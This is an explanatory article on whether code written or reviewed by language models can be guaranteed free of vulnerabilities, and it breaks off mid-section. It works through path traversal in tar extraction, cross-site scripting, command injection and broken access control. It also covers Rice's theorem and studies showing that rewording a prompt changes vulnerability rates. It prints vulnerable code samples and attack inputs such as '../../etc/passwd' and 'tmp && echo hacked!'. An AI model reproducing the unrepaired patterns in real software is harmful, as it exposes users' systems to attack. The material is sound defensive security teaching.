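# Can AI-written or AI-reviewed code be guaranteed free of a vulnerability?

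## What it would mean for code to be free of a vulnerability

A large language model is a program that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Computer code is text, so such a model can write programs from a request in ordinary English. Programmers also give these models finished code and ask them to find security flaws. A guarantee about code that a model wrote or checked might say that the code lacks a particular flaw, such as one that lets a stranger overwrite a password file. Whether anyone can give such a guarantee depends largely on what exactly it covers, as a very short program can show.

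### A function that unpacks an archive

The Python function below unpacks a tar archive, a single file that bundles many others and stores a name with each.

```python
import os, tarfile

def unpack(archive, folder):
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        for entry in tar:
            if entry.isfile():
                target = os.path.join(folder, entry.name)
                os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
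                with open(target, "wb") as out:
                    out.write(tar.extractfile(entry).read())
```

If the folder is `/srv/uploads` and the archive holds an entry called `notes.txt`, the function correctly writes `/srv/uploads/notes.txt`. But whoever made the archive chose the entry names, and one could be `../../etc/passwd`. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so the joined path `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd` leads to `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Unix machine's user accounts. If the function runs with enough privileges, it replaces that list with the contents of the entry. An entry called `/etc/passwd` works too, because `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part is an absolute path.

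This is path traversal, which MITRE lists as *CWE-22* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that numbers each kind of software flaw. The entry also describes repairs that fail. One is to delete every `../` from the name, but deleting the sequence twice from `.../...//` leaves `../`. Another is to check that the path starts with the right folder, but `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes that check and leads outside that folder.

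A repair that works replaces the line that sets `target`:

```python
root = os.path.realpath(folder)
target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, entry.name))
if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
    raise ValueError("entry leaves the folder")
```

Here `realpath` finds where a path leads by resolving every `..` and every symbolic link (a file that points to another location). The program then stops unless the resulting path is inside the folder.

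For this version, a single argument covers all archives. It assumes that the folder exists and is empty at the start, that no other program touches it while the function runs, and that Python's library functions behave as documented. The function writes only to `target`, and only if `target` lies inside the folder. By then, `target` contains no `..`. The function creates only ordinary files and directories, never links, so nothing inside the folder can divert a write elsewhere. (An entry named `.` resolves to the folder itself, and trying to open a folder for writing fails.) So no archive can make the function write outside the folder. This is an informal proof, and it depends on assumptions such as the empty folder, because a link left there earlier could divert a write outside.

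### Bugs, vulnerabilities and specifications

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do, and a bug is a departure from it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the program do what its owner did not permit. A vulnerability class is a kind of flaw with a common cause, such as path traversal. Bugs and vulnerabilities overlap but are not the same. MITRE notes that a path traversal that only an administrator can exploit may be valid behaviour or, at worst, "a bug instead of a vulnerability", since the administrator could have overwritten the file anyway.

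"Bug-free" therefore has no meaning without a specification. Python's developers once disagreed over whether this same flaw was a bug. In August 2007 someone reported that a crafted tar archive could make `extractall`, the function in Python's standard library for unpacking such archives, overwrite `/etc/passwd`. Löwis (2007), in *tarfile and directory traversal vulnerability*, replied on the developers' mailing list, "I must admit I fail to see the bug." The program had carried out the archive's instruction to overwrite the file, and he asked which specification made such an archive incorrect. A few days later Gustäbel (2007), in *tarfile insecure pathname extraction*, concluded that the module "does nothing wrong" because it conformed to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. He added a warning to the documentation and left the code unchanged. Yet *PSF-2007-2* (2007), an entry dated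 the same week in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, classes the same behaviour as CWE-22.

Löwis had a point, since the function was correct by the POSIX standard, even though it failed the requirement "never writes outside the folder". In *PEP 706*, a proposal to change the language, Viktorin (2023) traced the trouble to two uses with different needs. Someone who restores a backup of a whole machine wants every link and permission back as it was, while someone who unpacks a bundle of data mostly wants no surprises. He proposed named filters for the separate uses, and the strictest, `data`, refuses entries that would end up outside the destination. It has been the default since Python 3.14, according to the *tarfile* documentation. A program that calls `extractall` on a current Python therefore gets this protection automatically, but one that joins the paths by hand, like the function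 above, does not.

Python documented what the filters should prevent, but people soon found ways around them. In June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* disclosed four bypasses, the worst of which allowed writes anywhere outside the extraction folder. (A CVE number identifies a single vulnerability, whereas a CWE number identifies a class of them.) The announcement included a few lines of protective code for users who could not upgrade, and those lines were corrected within half an hour. In June 2026, Ulbrych (2026), in *tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*, reported that crafted links could still place files outside the folder. Later that month, Ulbrych (2026), in *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory*, attributed another escape to an incomplete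 fix for one of the 2025 flaws. The specification made it clear that these were bugs, but even after several rounds of expert repair there was no proof that the filters met it.

Even "never writes outside the folder" is not precise enough, because it leaves open whether creating an empty directory counts as a write. *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows creation of directories outside the destination* (Ulbrych, August 2026) describes an entry name that leaves the destination folder and then returns to it. Python checked the resolved path, which was inside the folder, but created the intermediate directories from the name as given, leaving empty directories outside. All file contents stayed inside. Python's security team treated this as a medium-severity vulnerability. The property used here is therefore that the program creates, changes or deletes no file or directory outside the folder.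 The repaired function satisfies it because it uses the resolved path for the directories as well.

The property is also narrow. A program can satisfy it while letting an archive fill the disk, or while unpacking nothing. Ensuring that the program is useful requires a second specification that states what it must achieve.

### How a language model writes a program

A code generator, in what follows, is a language model that writes programs from requests, either alone or as an agent that can also run tools. The model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket. Given the request and whatever it has produced so far, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the program is complete.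 If $x$ is the request and the program $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole program is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

So a request determines a probability distribution over programs rather than a single program, and each run samples one program from it.

A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draws are. A token with score $z_i$ gets the probability

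$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

In an invented example, the model has just written the line that sets `target` in the first version of the function, and only two tokens can come next: one that begins a safety check, with score 2, and one that begins the write, with score 0. The software picks the check in 88% of draws at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 2, and 98% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring token every time.

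The exponential function is never zero, so at any temperature above zero, every program that fits the length limit has some probability, including the flawed one. In practice, many services exclude the least likely tokens, and a particular flawed program may be too improbable for anyone ever to see. Even at temperature zero, rewording the same task changes the scores, so the highest-scoring continuation may be the check under one wording and the bare write under another.

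The scores come from training, and *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers train these models mainly on publicly available open-source code. The first version of The Stack, a collection of such code, held 6 terabytes in 358 programming languages. Viktorin remarks that many people who unpack archives skip the inspection or get it wrong, so the training material presumably contains plenty of functions like the unrepaired one above. Testing whether the program works may not distinguish the repaired and unrepaired versions, because both produce the same files from a harmless archive. Ji and colleagues criticized the standard tests of the time for rewarding code that worked and ignoring whether it was secure. In their own trial, almost half of the snippets from five models contained bugs, but they had chosen requests likely to produce bugs,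 and those models are now old.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The notation $\text{ok}(P, a)$ means that running program $P$ on archive $a$ does not create, change or delete anything outside the folder. A guarantee could mean any of three things.

The program claim concerns one finished program: it is safe on every input.

$$\text{Safe}(P): \quad \text{for all archives } a, \ \text{ok}(P, a)$$

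The generator claim concerns the model that writes programs. For every request, every program it can produce is safe.

$$\text{for all requests } x \text{ and all } P \text{ with } p(P \mid x) > 0, \ \text{Safe}(P)$$

The reviewer claim is that whenever an AI reviewer reports no path traversal flaws in a program $P$, $P$ has none. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads code and reports vulnerabilities in it. It also samples its answer, so its reports can differ between runs. Let $R(P, r)$ be the set of path traversal flaws it reports in $P$ on run $r$.

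$$\text{for all } P \text{ and all runs } r, \text{ if } R(P, r) = \varnothing \text{ then } \text{Safe}(P)$$

False alarms do not count against the reviewer claim. Only a missed flaw does.

The program claim can be true, and provable, while the generator claim is false. If a generator writes the repaired function 999 times out of 1,000 and the original version once, that one failure makes the generator claim false. The argument about the repaired function still holds, because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. Similarly, if a reviewer passes the original function on one run in a hundred, the reviewer claim is false, but the repaired function is as safe as before.

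If the generator claim held, every program from that generator would be safe without further inspection, and if the reviewer claim held, one clean report would be enough to establish that the program under review is safe. But one safe program doesn't show that the model always writes safe programs, and neither does a high success rate. If each program is independently safe with probability 99.9%, the chance that a thousand of them are all safe is about 37%.

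The generator claim also has to specify which requests it covers. If "leave out the path check, it is slow" counts as a legitimate request, a model that complies makes the claim false. A generator that always returns an empty program satisfies the claim. As with single programs, safety alone is easy to achieve, so the important question is whether a generator can be safe and still write the programs users request.

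### Rice's theorem

A well-known mathematical result gives reason to doubt guarantees about programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and undecidable if no procedure can take any program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program has it. Never writing outside the folder is one such property.

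To prove this case, suppose a checker $D$ always stops and correctly determines whether a program is safe. Take any program $Q$ and any input $w$, and build a new program $P$ that ignores its archive, runs $Q$ on $w$ with $Q$'s own file operations disabled, and then overwrites `/etc/passwd`. If $Q$ stops, $P$ overwrites the file and is unsafe; if $Q$ runs forever, $P$ never reaches that step and is safe. So $D$ could be used to determine whether any program $Q$ stops on any input $w$.

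But Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that. If a procedure could predict whether any program stops, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own text and then does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The prediction would be wrong either way, so $D$ cannot exist.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states. Searching them all is possible in principle but not in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states.

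The theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program, so some particular programs can still be proved safe. The repaired function was easy to reason about because it is simple and its author made the reason for its safety visible. A programmer or a model can write code with the proof in mind, instead of starting with an arbitrary program and trying to work out whether it is safe.

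It also leaves room for procedures that err in only one direction. Møller and Schwartzbach conclude in *Static Program Analysis*, from the results of Turing and Rice, that automated reasoning about programs must generally approximate. According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis can be any two of automatic, certain to finish, and exact, but not all three. A sound analysis gives up exactness. It may reject safe programs, but it never passes a program that contains the flaw it looks for. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists this conservative approximation as one of two practical responses, the other being to restrict the kind of program allowed.

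For example, a small language might let programs touch files only through a handful of named functions, and a checker might accept a program only if it does all its writing through one function that someone has proved safe. A computer can check this rule by reading the program's text, and the check always finishes. The rule keeps out every unsafe program, but it also rejects some harmless ones, such as a program that writes a fixed `report.txt` through a different function. The programmer then has to rewrite that program to follow the rule.

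Rice's theorem rules out a reviewer, human or artificial, that follows a fixed procedure and judges every program correctly, with no missed vulnerabilities and no false alarms. It does not refute the generator claim or the reviewer claim, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. A reviewer that raised an alarm at every program would satisfy the reviewer claim but would be useless. A generator that released only programs passing the toy rule would satisfy the generator claim, even if the model inside it often drafted unsafe code, and it could still be of some use. Whether a language model without such a filter satisfies either claim is a matter for experiment.

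## How rewording a request changes whether the code is vulnerable

In one such experiment, Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, tested two requests for the same small web page, which greets a visitor by the name given in the web address, as in `/hello?name=Ada`. Both requests ask for an application built with Flask, a Python library for websites, that renders a template using Jinja2, the library that fills in Flask's page templates. One asks for "a Flask web application with a single route", and the other asks for a Flask application "featuring a solitary route that utilizes a Jinja2 environment". The researchers used CodeLlama 34B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to generate 25 programs from each request. All 25 programs from the "single route" request were vulnerable, and none from the "solitary route" request were.

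The difference lies in which function fills in the template. In outline:

```python
# vulnerable
env = Environment(loader=FileSystemLoader("templates"))
return env.get_template("hello.html").render(name=name)

# safe
return render_template("hello.html", name=name)
```

A Jinja2 environment inserts the name unchanged unless the `autoescape` option is on, and it was off in all 25 vulnerable programs. An attacker can therefore send someone a link in which the "name" is JavaScript, and the victim's browser will run it as if it came from the site. This is cross-site scripting, or CWE-79. Flask's own `render_template` escapes the name by default, replacing characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text. Both wordings asked for a Jinja2 environment, so the safe programs followed the request less literally.

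Luck cannot explain this. If every program had the same probability $p$ of being vulnerable under both wordings, the chance of getting 25 out of 25 and then 0 out of 25 would be $p^{25}(1-p)^{25}$, which is at most about one in $10^{15}$. Vallez and colleagues picked a striking pair out of several thousand possible ones, but even among that many pairs, such a result would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

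### Measuring exposure across wordings

The pair belongs to a set of 17 Python tasks adapted from *Asleep at the Keyboard*, a 2021 benchmark of programming situations in which an obvious solution contains a known flaw. Vallez and colleagues rewrote the tasks as English requests (one was to unpack a tar archive into a folder) and collected ten rewordings of each from ChatGPT 3.5. Seven open-weight models then each wrote 25 programs for every task's 11 wordings at temperature 0.2, or 4,675 programs per model. The researchers used CodeQL, a static analyser (a tool that examines source code without running it), to check each program only for the flaw its task was meant to provoke. Between 14% and 32% of the valid programs had that flaw, depending on the model.

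For three tasks, rewording the request greatly changed the share of vulnerable programs on many of the models. For the Flask page, it did so only on CodeLlama 34B. Rewording had little effect on other tasks, including three that risked SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The models almost always wrote safe code for those three.

To put a number on the risk from a request, Vallez and colleagues define its Prompt Exposure:

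$$\text{PE}_x = \max\left(0,\ \log_b\left(\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{y \in \Phi_x} b^{\,\text{CVSS}_y} \cdot P_y \cdot R_y\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original request, and $\Phi_x$ is the set containing $x$ and its $N = 10$ rewordings. The sum runs over each wording $y$ in $\Phi_x$.

$P_y$ is the share of the model's valid programs that are vulnerable when the request uses wording $y$. For the two Flask requests, it is 1 and 0 respectively.

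$\text{CVSS}_y$ is the flaw's severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Real scores depend on where a program runs, which nobody knows for a test program, so Vallez and colleagues use a typical score for each class of flaw, calculated from vulnerabilities published between January and September 2025. Cross-site scripting gets 6.4 and path traversal 7.7.

$R_y$ estimates how likely someone is to phrase the request that way. It comes from the wording's perplexity, which measures how surprising a reference language model finds the text:

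$$R_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\text{PPL}(y) - 20)/10}}$$

A natural sentence with a perplexity of 10 gets 0.73, and an odd one with a perplexity of 40 gets 0.12. A flaw that appears only with bizarre wording therefore adds little to the score.

The base $b$ is 2, so one extra point of severity doubles a wording's weight in the average. The logarithm converts the average back to the severity scale, and the maximum keeps the score from going below zero. Suppose a cross-site scripting task has two wordings, each with $R_y = 0.7$, and the model's code is always vulnerable under one and never under the other. The score is $6.4 + \log_2 0.35$, or about 4.9. If both wordings always gave vulnerable code, the score would be about 5.9. So halving the rate of flawed programs lowers the score by just one point.

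The formula also gives a score of zero when a flaw is rare but present. For cross-site scripting, the score is zero whenever the average of $P_y \cdot R_y$ is below $2^{-6.4}$, about 1.2%. Five of the seven models scored 0.0 on the Flask page, but if each wording had $R_y = 0.7$, a model could have written four vulnerable programs out of 275 and still scored zero. At the other extreme, every model scored 6.9 or 7.0 on one of the path traversal tasks. Scores that close together suggest that nearly every program was vulnerable, whatever the wording.

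Prompt Exposure is a reasonable way to decide which flaws to fix first, though Vallez and colleagues acknowledge that assigning one severity to a whole class of flaws is crude. It's less useful for a guarantee because it averages over wordings, while the generator claim depends on the worst wording.

### Changing a single letter

ChatGPT's rewordings change many words at once, so they don't show the smallest change that can affect whether the code is vulnerable. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, changed one token at a time. They made 18 mutations for each token in a request: six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six swapped the whole token for a similar one. The requests averaged between 100 and 146 tokens, depending on the model and the language, so each task had roughly 2,000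 altered versions.

The tasks came from CWEval, a benchmark that uses one set of tests to check whether each program works and another to check whether it has a particular flaw, so a program that avoids the flaw by doing nothing doesn't count as a success. Three open-weight models, CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B, wrote the programs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Even on the unaltered requests, Qwen3-Coder, the best of the three, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 33% of the tasks in C and 56% in Python.

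One task was to unpack a tar archive, returning `True` on success and `False` otherwise. Given the original request, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code that checked each entry's path and stopped if the entry would end up outside the destination folder. When Sternfeld and colleagues changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model wrote code that checked that the archive and the folder existed, then called `extractall` without checking the entries' paths.

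The "secure" and "vulnerable" labels in this example are only approximate. The "secure" version uses `os.path.commonprefix`, which compares paths one character at a time, so it would accept `/srv/uploads-old/x` as being inside `/srv/uploads`. It passed the benchmark's tests, but it fails the requirement that nothing outside the folder changes. Python 3.14's default filter would give the vulnerable version some protection.

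In another case, Qwen3-Coder was asked for a C++ function that lists a folder's contents. It first wrote a version that passed the folder's name to the `ls` program as a separate argument. After a three-letter change to the request turned "path" into "LotY", it instead pasted the name into a shell command, so a folder name of `tmp && echo hacked!` would make the computer run `echo hacked!` as well. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the change removed a clue that the name came from an untrusted user. I doubt this, since the altered request still describes the folder as "user-provided" twice.

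Some mutations made the code safer. When mutations damaged the words "user ID" in one request, Qwen3-Coder added a previously missing check that the ID contained only letters and digits. Overall, the mutations did more harm than good, particularly with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and the most harmful ones tended to be in the middle of the request. For most tokens, only a few of the 18 mutations changed the outcome, so the exact letters mattered as well as the position. Larger models were not necessarily more robust. In a follow-up test, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss tended to be more fragile than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

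Random sampling is unlikely to explain these results, because Sternfeld and colleagues ran the main experiment at temperature 0, where the same request should produce the same program every time. To check this, they generated three programs for each of 324 combinations of model and unaltered task. The verdicts differed in only two combinations, which they attribute to rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic. Rounding could still explain a single changed verdict, but their main comparison counts only tasks where at least ten mutations changed the outcome. They also repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8, using ten programs per request and a statistical test to distinguish real effects from sampling noise, and found broadly similar results.

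Temperature 0 also simplifies the generator claim. The model writes one program for each request, so the claim is that every one of these programs is safe. The "otherwiseV" request is a counterexample for DeepSeek-Coder. Lowering the temperature makes a model's output repeatable, whether or not that output is vulnerable.

### Predicting the flaw before the model writes any code

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Sternfeld and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden state of the request's last token whether the resulting program would be both working and secure. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen good case higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

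The average was about 0.70, but it varied by type of flaw. It was 0.753 for input-handling flaws, such as path traversal and command injection, and 0.674 for insecure defaults, such as a weak encryption algorithm or a predictable random value.

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that fixing an input-handling flaw usually changes the shape of the function, by adding a check between the input and the place where the program uses it. That shape may be determined before the model starts writing. An insecure default is often one word or number in an otherwise identical line, and it may not be determined until the model reaches that line. This explanation is plausible but not yet established, because they sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, and a probe can only show that information is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it. They propose running probes while the model is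 writing, which should make insecure defaults easier to predict if the explanation is right.

Even the better AUC, 0.753, is too low for the probe to screen requests reliably, because the probe still ranks a bad case above a good one about a quarter of the time.

### Shorter and vaguer requests

People also leave things out of their requests. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) took 150 requests, used a parser to split each sentence into grammatical parts, and deleted one part at a time. This gave 4,320 shortened requests for each of three languages, which they ran on three open models from 2024. Some deletions removed part of the task, so not all the shortened requests are strict rewordings.

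Most deletions from the requests made little difference. In Python, CodeQL flagged 37% to 41% of the programs written from the full requests, depending on the model, and 39% to 45% of those written from the shortened ones. In Java, the rate for one model rose from 5.5% with the full requests to 9.6% with the shortened ones, and the rates for the others barely changed. CodeQL flagged almost no C programs with either version.

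Cicalese and colleagues also report that deletions from later sentences were especially dangerous in Python, with vulnerability rates that sometimes reached 100%. But they compared the resulting programs with all the others in the dataset instead of with programs from the same requests left intact. Only long requests have a sixth or seventh sentence to delete from, and those requests may simply describe riskier tasks.

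Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, varied the clarity of the whole request. They wrote 165 tasks at four levels of clarity, from an expert's precise description to a novice's rough idea, and none of the requests mentioned security. Ten models wrote the code, with Claude Sonnet 4 among the newest. At each level they also tested two paraphrases, one that changed the words and sentence structures and one that reordered the information. The table gives the percentage of working programs that were vulnerable, averaged over the models.

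| Kind of flaw | Clearest: original | New words | New order | Vaguest: original | New words | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| Handling of errors and exceptions | 23.1 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 53.0 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9 | 31.3 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 38.3 |
| Injection | 31.3 | 32.7 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

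Vague requests led to much worse access control and error handling but had little effect on injection vulnerabilities. The vaguest requests also contained contradictions, which may explain part of the effect. Paraphrasing requests hardly changed the averages.

That is consistent with the Flask example, because an average can stay the same while individual results change. Suppose one wording gives vulnerable code for task A and safe code for task B, and another wording does the opposite. The average is 50% both times, even though both results have changed. Wang and colleagues show that paraphrasing doesn't consistently make code safer or more vulnerable, but their averages can't show how often it changes the result for a particular task.

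### Flaws that survive a rewording

Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, approached the question from the other side and asked how many flaws stay when the wording changes. They studied 1,050 programs from six models. These were complete web applications, and the models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. For the rewording measure, each task had an original request and four rephrasings. Its persistence score is

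$$\frac{\text{number of flaws that appear under more than one wording}}{\text{number of flaws that appear under at least one wording}}.$$

Persistence, the share of a model's flaws that appeared under at least two of the five wordings, averaged 12% across tasks for Grok, 21% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 23% for GPT-5.2, 25% for Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Gemini 3 Flash and 36% for Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor. Most flaws therefore appeared under just one wording. The higher figures that Kordonsky and colleagues emphasize, about half for Composer and GPT-5.2, are for a single task.

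The other flaws may have disappeared by chance rather than because of the rewording, since the number of applications implies that each model wrote only one per wording. A flaw that turns up at random in 10% of programs, whatever the request says, has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five programs and an 8% chance of appearing more than once, which gives a persistence of about 20%. Random rates between 6% and 18% would reproduce the whole range of persistence, from 12% to 36%. Separating the effect of wording from chance would take repeated samples of each wording, as in the Flask experiment.

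The rephrasings weren't always equivalent to the original request. In one printed example, the original asks for a data platform with text editing and management of a "resource tree", but the fourth rephrasing mentions neither. If the model leaves out a feature, it also leaves out any flaw that feature would have had. The labels came from two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, which can miss flaws or raise false alarms, though Kordonsky and colleagues checked a random subset by hand.

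The same flaws tended to appear with the same features. When Kordonsky and colleagues grouped programs by feature, such as logging in or uploading a file, between 31% and 51% of the flaws linked to a feature appeared in more than one program. This fits the idea that a model usually builds each feature in one of a few ways, some of them unsafe.

### Why the wording matters

These findings make sense if a model can write both safe and unsafe code for a task, and the wording of the request changes how likely each is. CodeLlama could write the Flask page safely, and DeepSeek-Coder could write a path check. Neither request asked for those precautions, so a program without them also seemed to fit the request.

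A simplified calculation shows how a small shift can have a large effect. Suppose the choice comes down to one token, and let $d$ be the score of the unsafe option minus the score of the safe one. From the temperature formula, the probability of the unsafe option is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

If a rewording changes $d$ from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27% at temperature 1. It falls from 99.3% to 0.7% at temperature 0.2, which Vallez and colleagues used, and from 100% to 0% at temperature 0. So a modest change in the scores is enough to produce the complete reversal in the Flask example if the two options started close together.

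If they start far apart, the same rewording has almost no effect. At low temperature, the code stays safe nearly every time when $d$ changes from −5 to −3, as with the SQL tasks, and stays vulnerable nearly every time when $d$ changes from 5 to 3. Paraphrases raise $d$ for some tasks and lower it for others, which would explain the steady averages that Wang and colleagues found. Removing useful detail seems to raise $d$ more consistently, at least for access control and error handling. Real programs involve many such choices, and each one affects the next, but the same reasoning applies.

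It is less clear why a given phrase raises or lowers the scores. Vallez and colleagues suggest that some wordings resemble the comments that accompany vulnerable code in the training data. That could explain the Flask pair, but they did not test this explanation, and it is harder to see how it would account for "otherwiseV".

### Newer models and requests for secure code

Most of the direct evidence comes from older open-weight models. Sternfeld and colleagues could not run their experiment on the leading closed models, partly because it needs many thousands of programs per model and partly because the companies don't expose their models' hidden states. Kordonsky and colleagues used stronger models, from late 2025, but their study has the problem with chance described above.

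For the frontier models of 2026, the closest evidence is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 as coding agents. It kept the task the same and varied the surrounding code and the instructions. The agents copied more vulnerabilities from the existing code when told to follow its style, and fewer when warned about that code, but the warnings did not stop the copying. The experiment did not test whether paraphrasing a request is enough to change whether these models' code is vulnerable, as it was with CodeLlama.

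Asking for secure code reduced vulnerabilities only slightly in one test. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave five older models 50 requests with an added instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The average vulnerability rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. GPT-4o improved by eight percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change, and Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse.

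More specific instructions don't eliminate vulnerabilities either. In *SecureForge* (2026), frontier models received requests for secure code that named the classes of flaw under test, but more than 13% of the time they still wrote programs that passed the functional tests and contained a vulnerability. An automated search for better system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, made the code significantly more secure, and the programs also passed more of their functional tests. A well-chosen instruction is therefore worth having, but it only makes a vulnerability less likely and doesn't rule it out.

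## What happens when a request or an input is nested inside a larger one

In most of these experiments, the model saw one standalone task and wrote one short program. In real projects, a request is usually part of something larger, such as an existing codebase or a long conversation. Input data can also be nested, for example when one piece of encoded text contains another. There is a remedy for nested data that works at any depth, but researchers have so far found only partial remedies for nested requests.

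### Rules that no single line can satisfy

Suppose a website stores private notes, and only a note's owner may read it. A model writes a function that shows a note and, some weeks later, another that searches the notes:

```python
@app.get("/notes/<int:note_id>")
def read_note(note_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT owner, text FROM notes WHERE id = ?", (note_id,)
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None or row["owner"] != session.get("user_id"):
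        abort(404)
    return {"text": row["text"]}

@app.get("/search")
def search():
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT text FROM notes WHERE text LIKE ?",
        (f"%{request.args['q']}%",)
    ).fetchall()
    return {"matches": [row["text"] for row in rows]}
```

Both functions use prepared statements, in which a `?` marks the place for the user's input and the database never treats that input as part of the command. This prevents SQL injection, and a reader can confirm it from the query alone. The ownership rule is harder to check. `read_note` follows it, but `search` returns matching notes from every user. No line of `search` is wrong in itself, since a site for public notes could use the same function safely.

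The rule covers every operation $o$ that can show someone a note:

$$\text{for all } o, u, n: \ \text{if } o \text{ shows note } n \text{ to user } u, \text{ then } u \text{ owns } n.$$

Each new feature that handles notes adds a case the rule must cover, so a programmer or a model can break the rule without changing any existing line. Someone who asks for "a search page" may not think to mention the rule, so the model has to infer it from code elsewhere in the project.

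Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security company Theori, draws a similar distinction in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. He argues that models understand well-documented flaws better, but that those flaws also take less context to find and fix. Models still struggle with flaws that "require system-level understanding", such as letting too many requests overload a server. Preventing an overload requires knowing how many requests the server should expect, and that number often isn't in the code.

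### Adding a feature to a large project

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on features of this kind. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a feature that a human developer once wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed. One AI agent removed the feature from the version before the fix, and another wrote a request describing what the feature should do, without mentioning the security problem. The agent being tested then had to put the feature back. The codebases averaged 236,000 lines.

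One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it was secure. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old vulnerable version passed the feature tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. They ran four models in three agent frameworks, which are software that lets a model read and edit files and run programs. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of tasks with a working solution, and the second is the percentage whose solution was also secure.

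| Framework | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent produced the most working solutions, but about four in five of them were vulnerable. These figures are not base rates for ordinary programming, because every task is one that a human developer got wrong the first time, so the original developers would have scored zero on security. All four models date from 2025, and a 2026 re-run tested newer ones.

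In one of the failures, the task was to write `verify_password()` for Django, a web framework. The function compares a password with the stored hash. Claude 4 Sonnet's version worked, but it returned immediately when there was no usable password to check. Django takes longer to reject a username that doesn't exist, so an attacker could time the responses and work out which usernames were real. Finding the flaw requires comparing the function with the rest of the login code.

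The standard prompt already reminded the agents to think about security, and more specific hints helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues named the class of flaw that each task risked, the share of secure solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they instead asked the agent to identify the likely classes itself, the share of secure solutions was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%.

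### Spreading a task over a conversation

SusVibes has no standalone version of each task, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the surrounding project. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) directly compared single requests with conversations in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*. They turned each of 792 tasks into three conversations, each with three requests. In one, the user built up the program in stages; in another, the user changed the requirements partway through; in the last, the user asked the model to reorganise its code. The final program had to pass the same tests as a program written from a single request.

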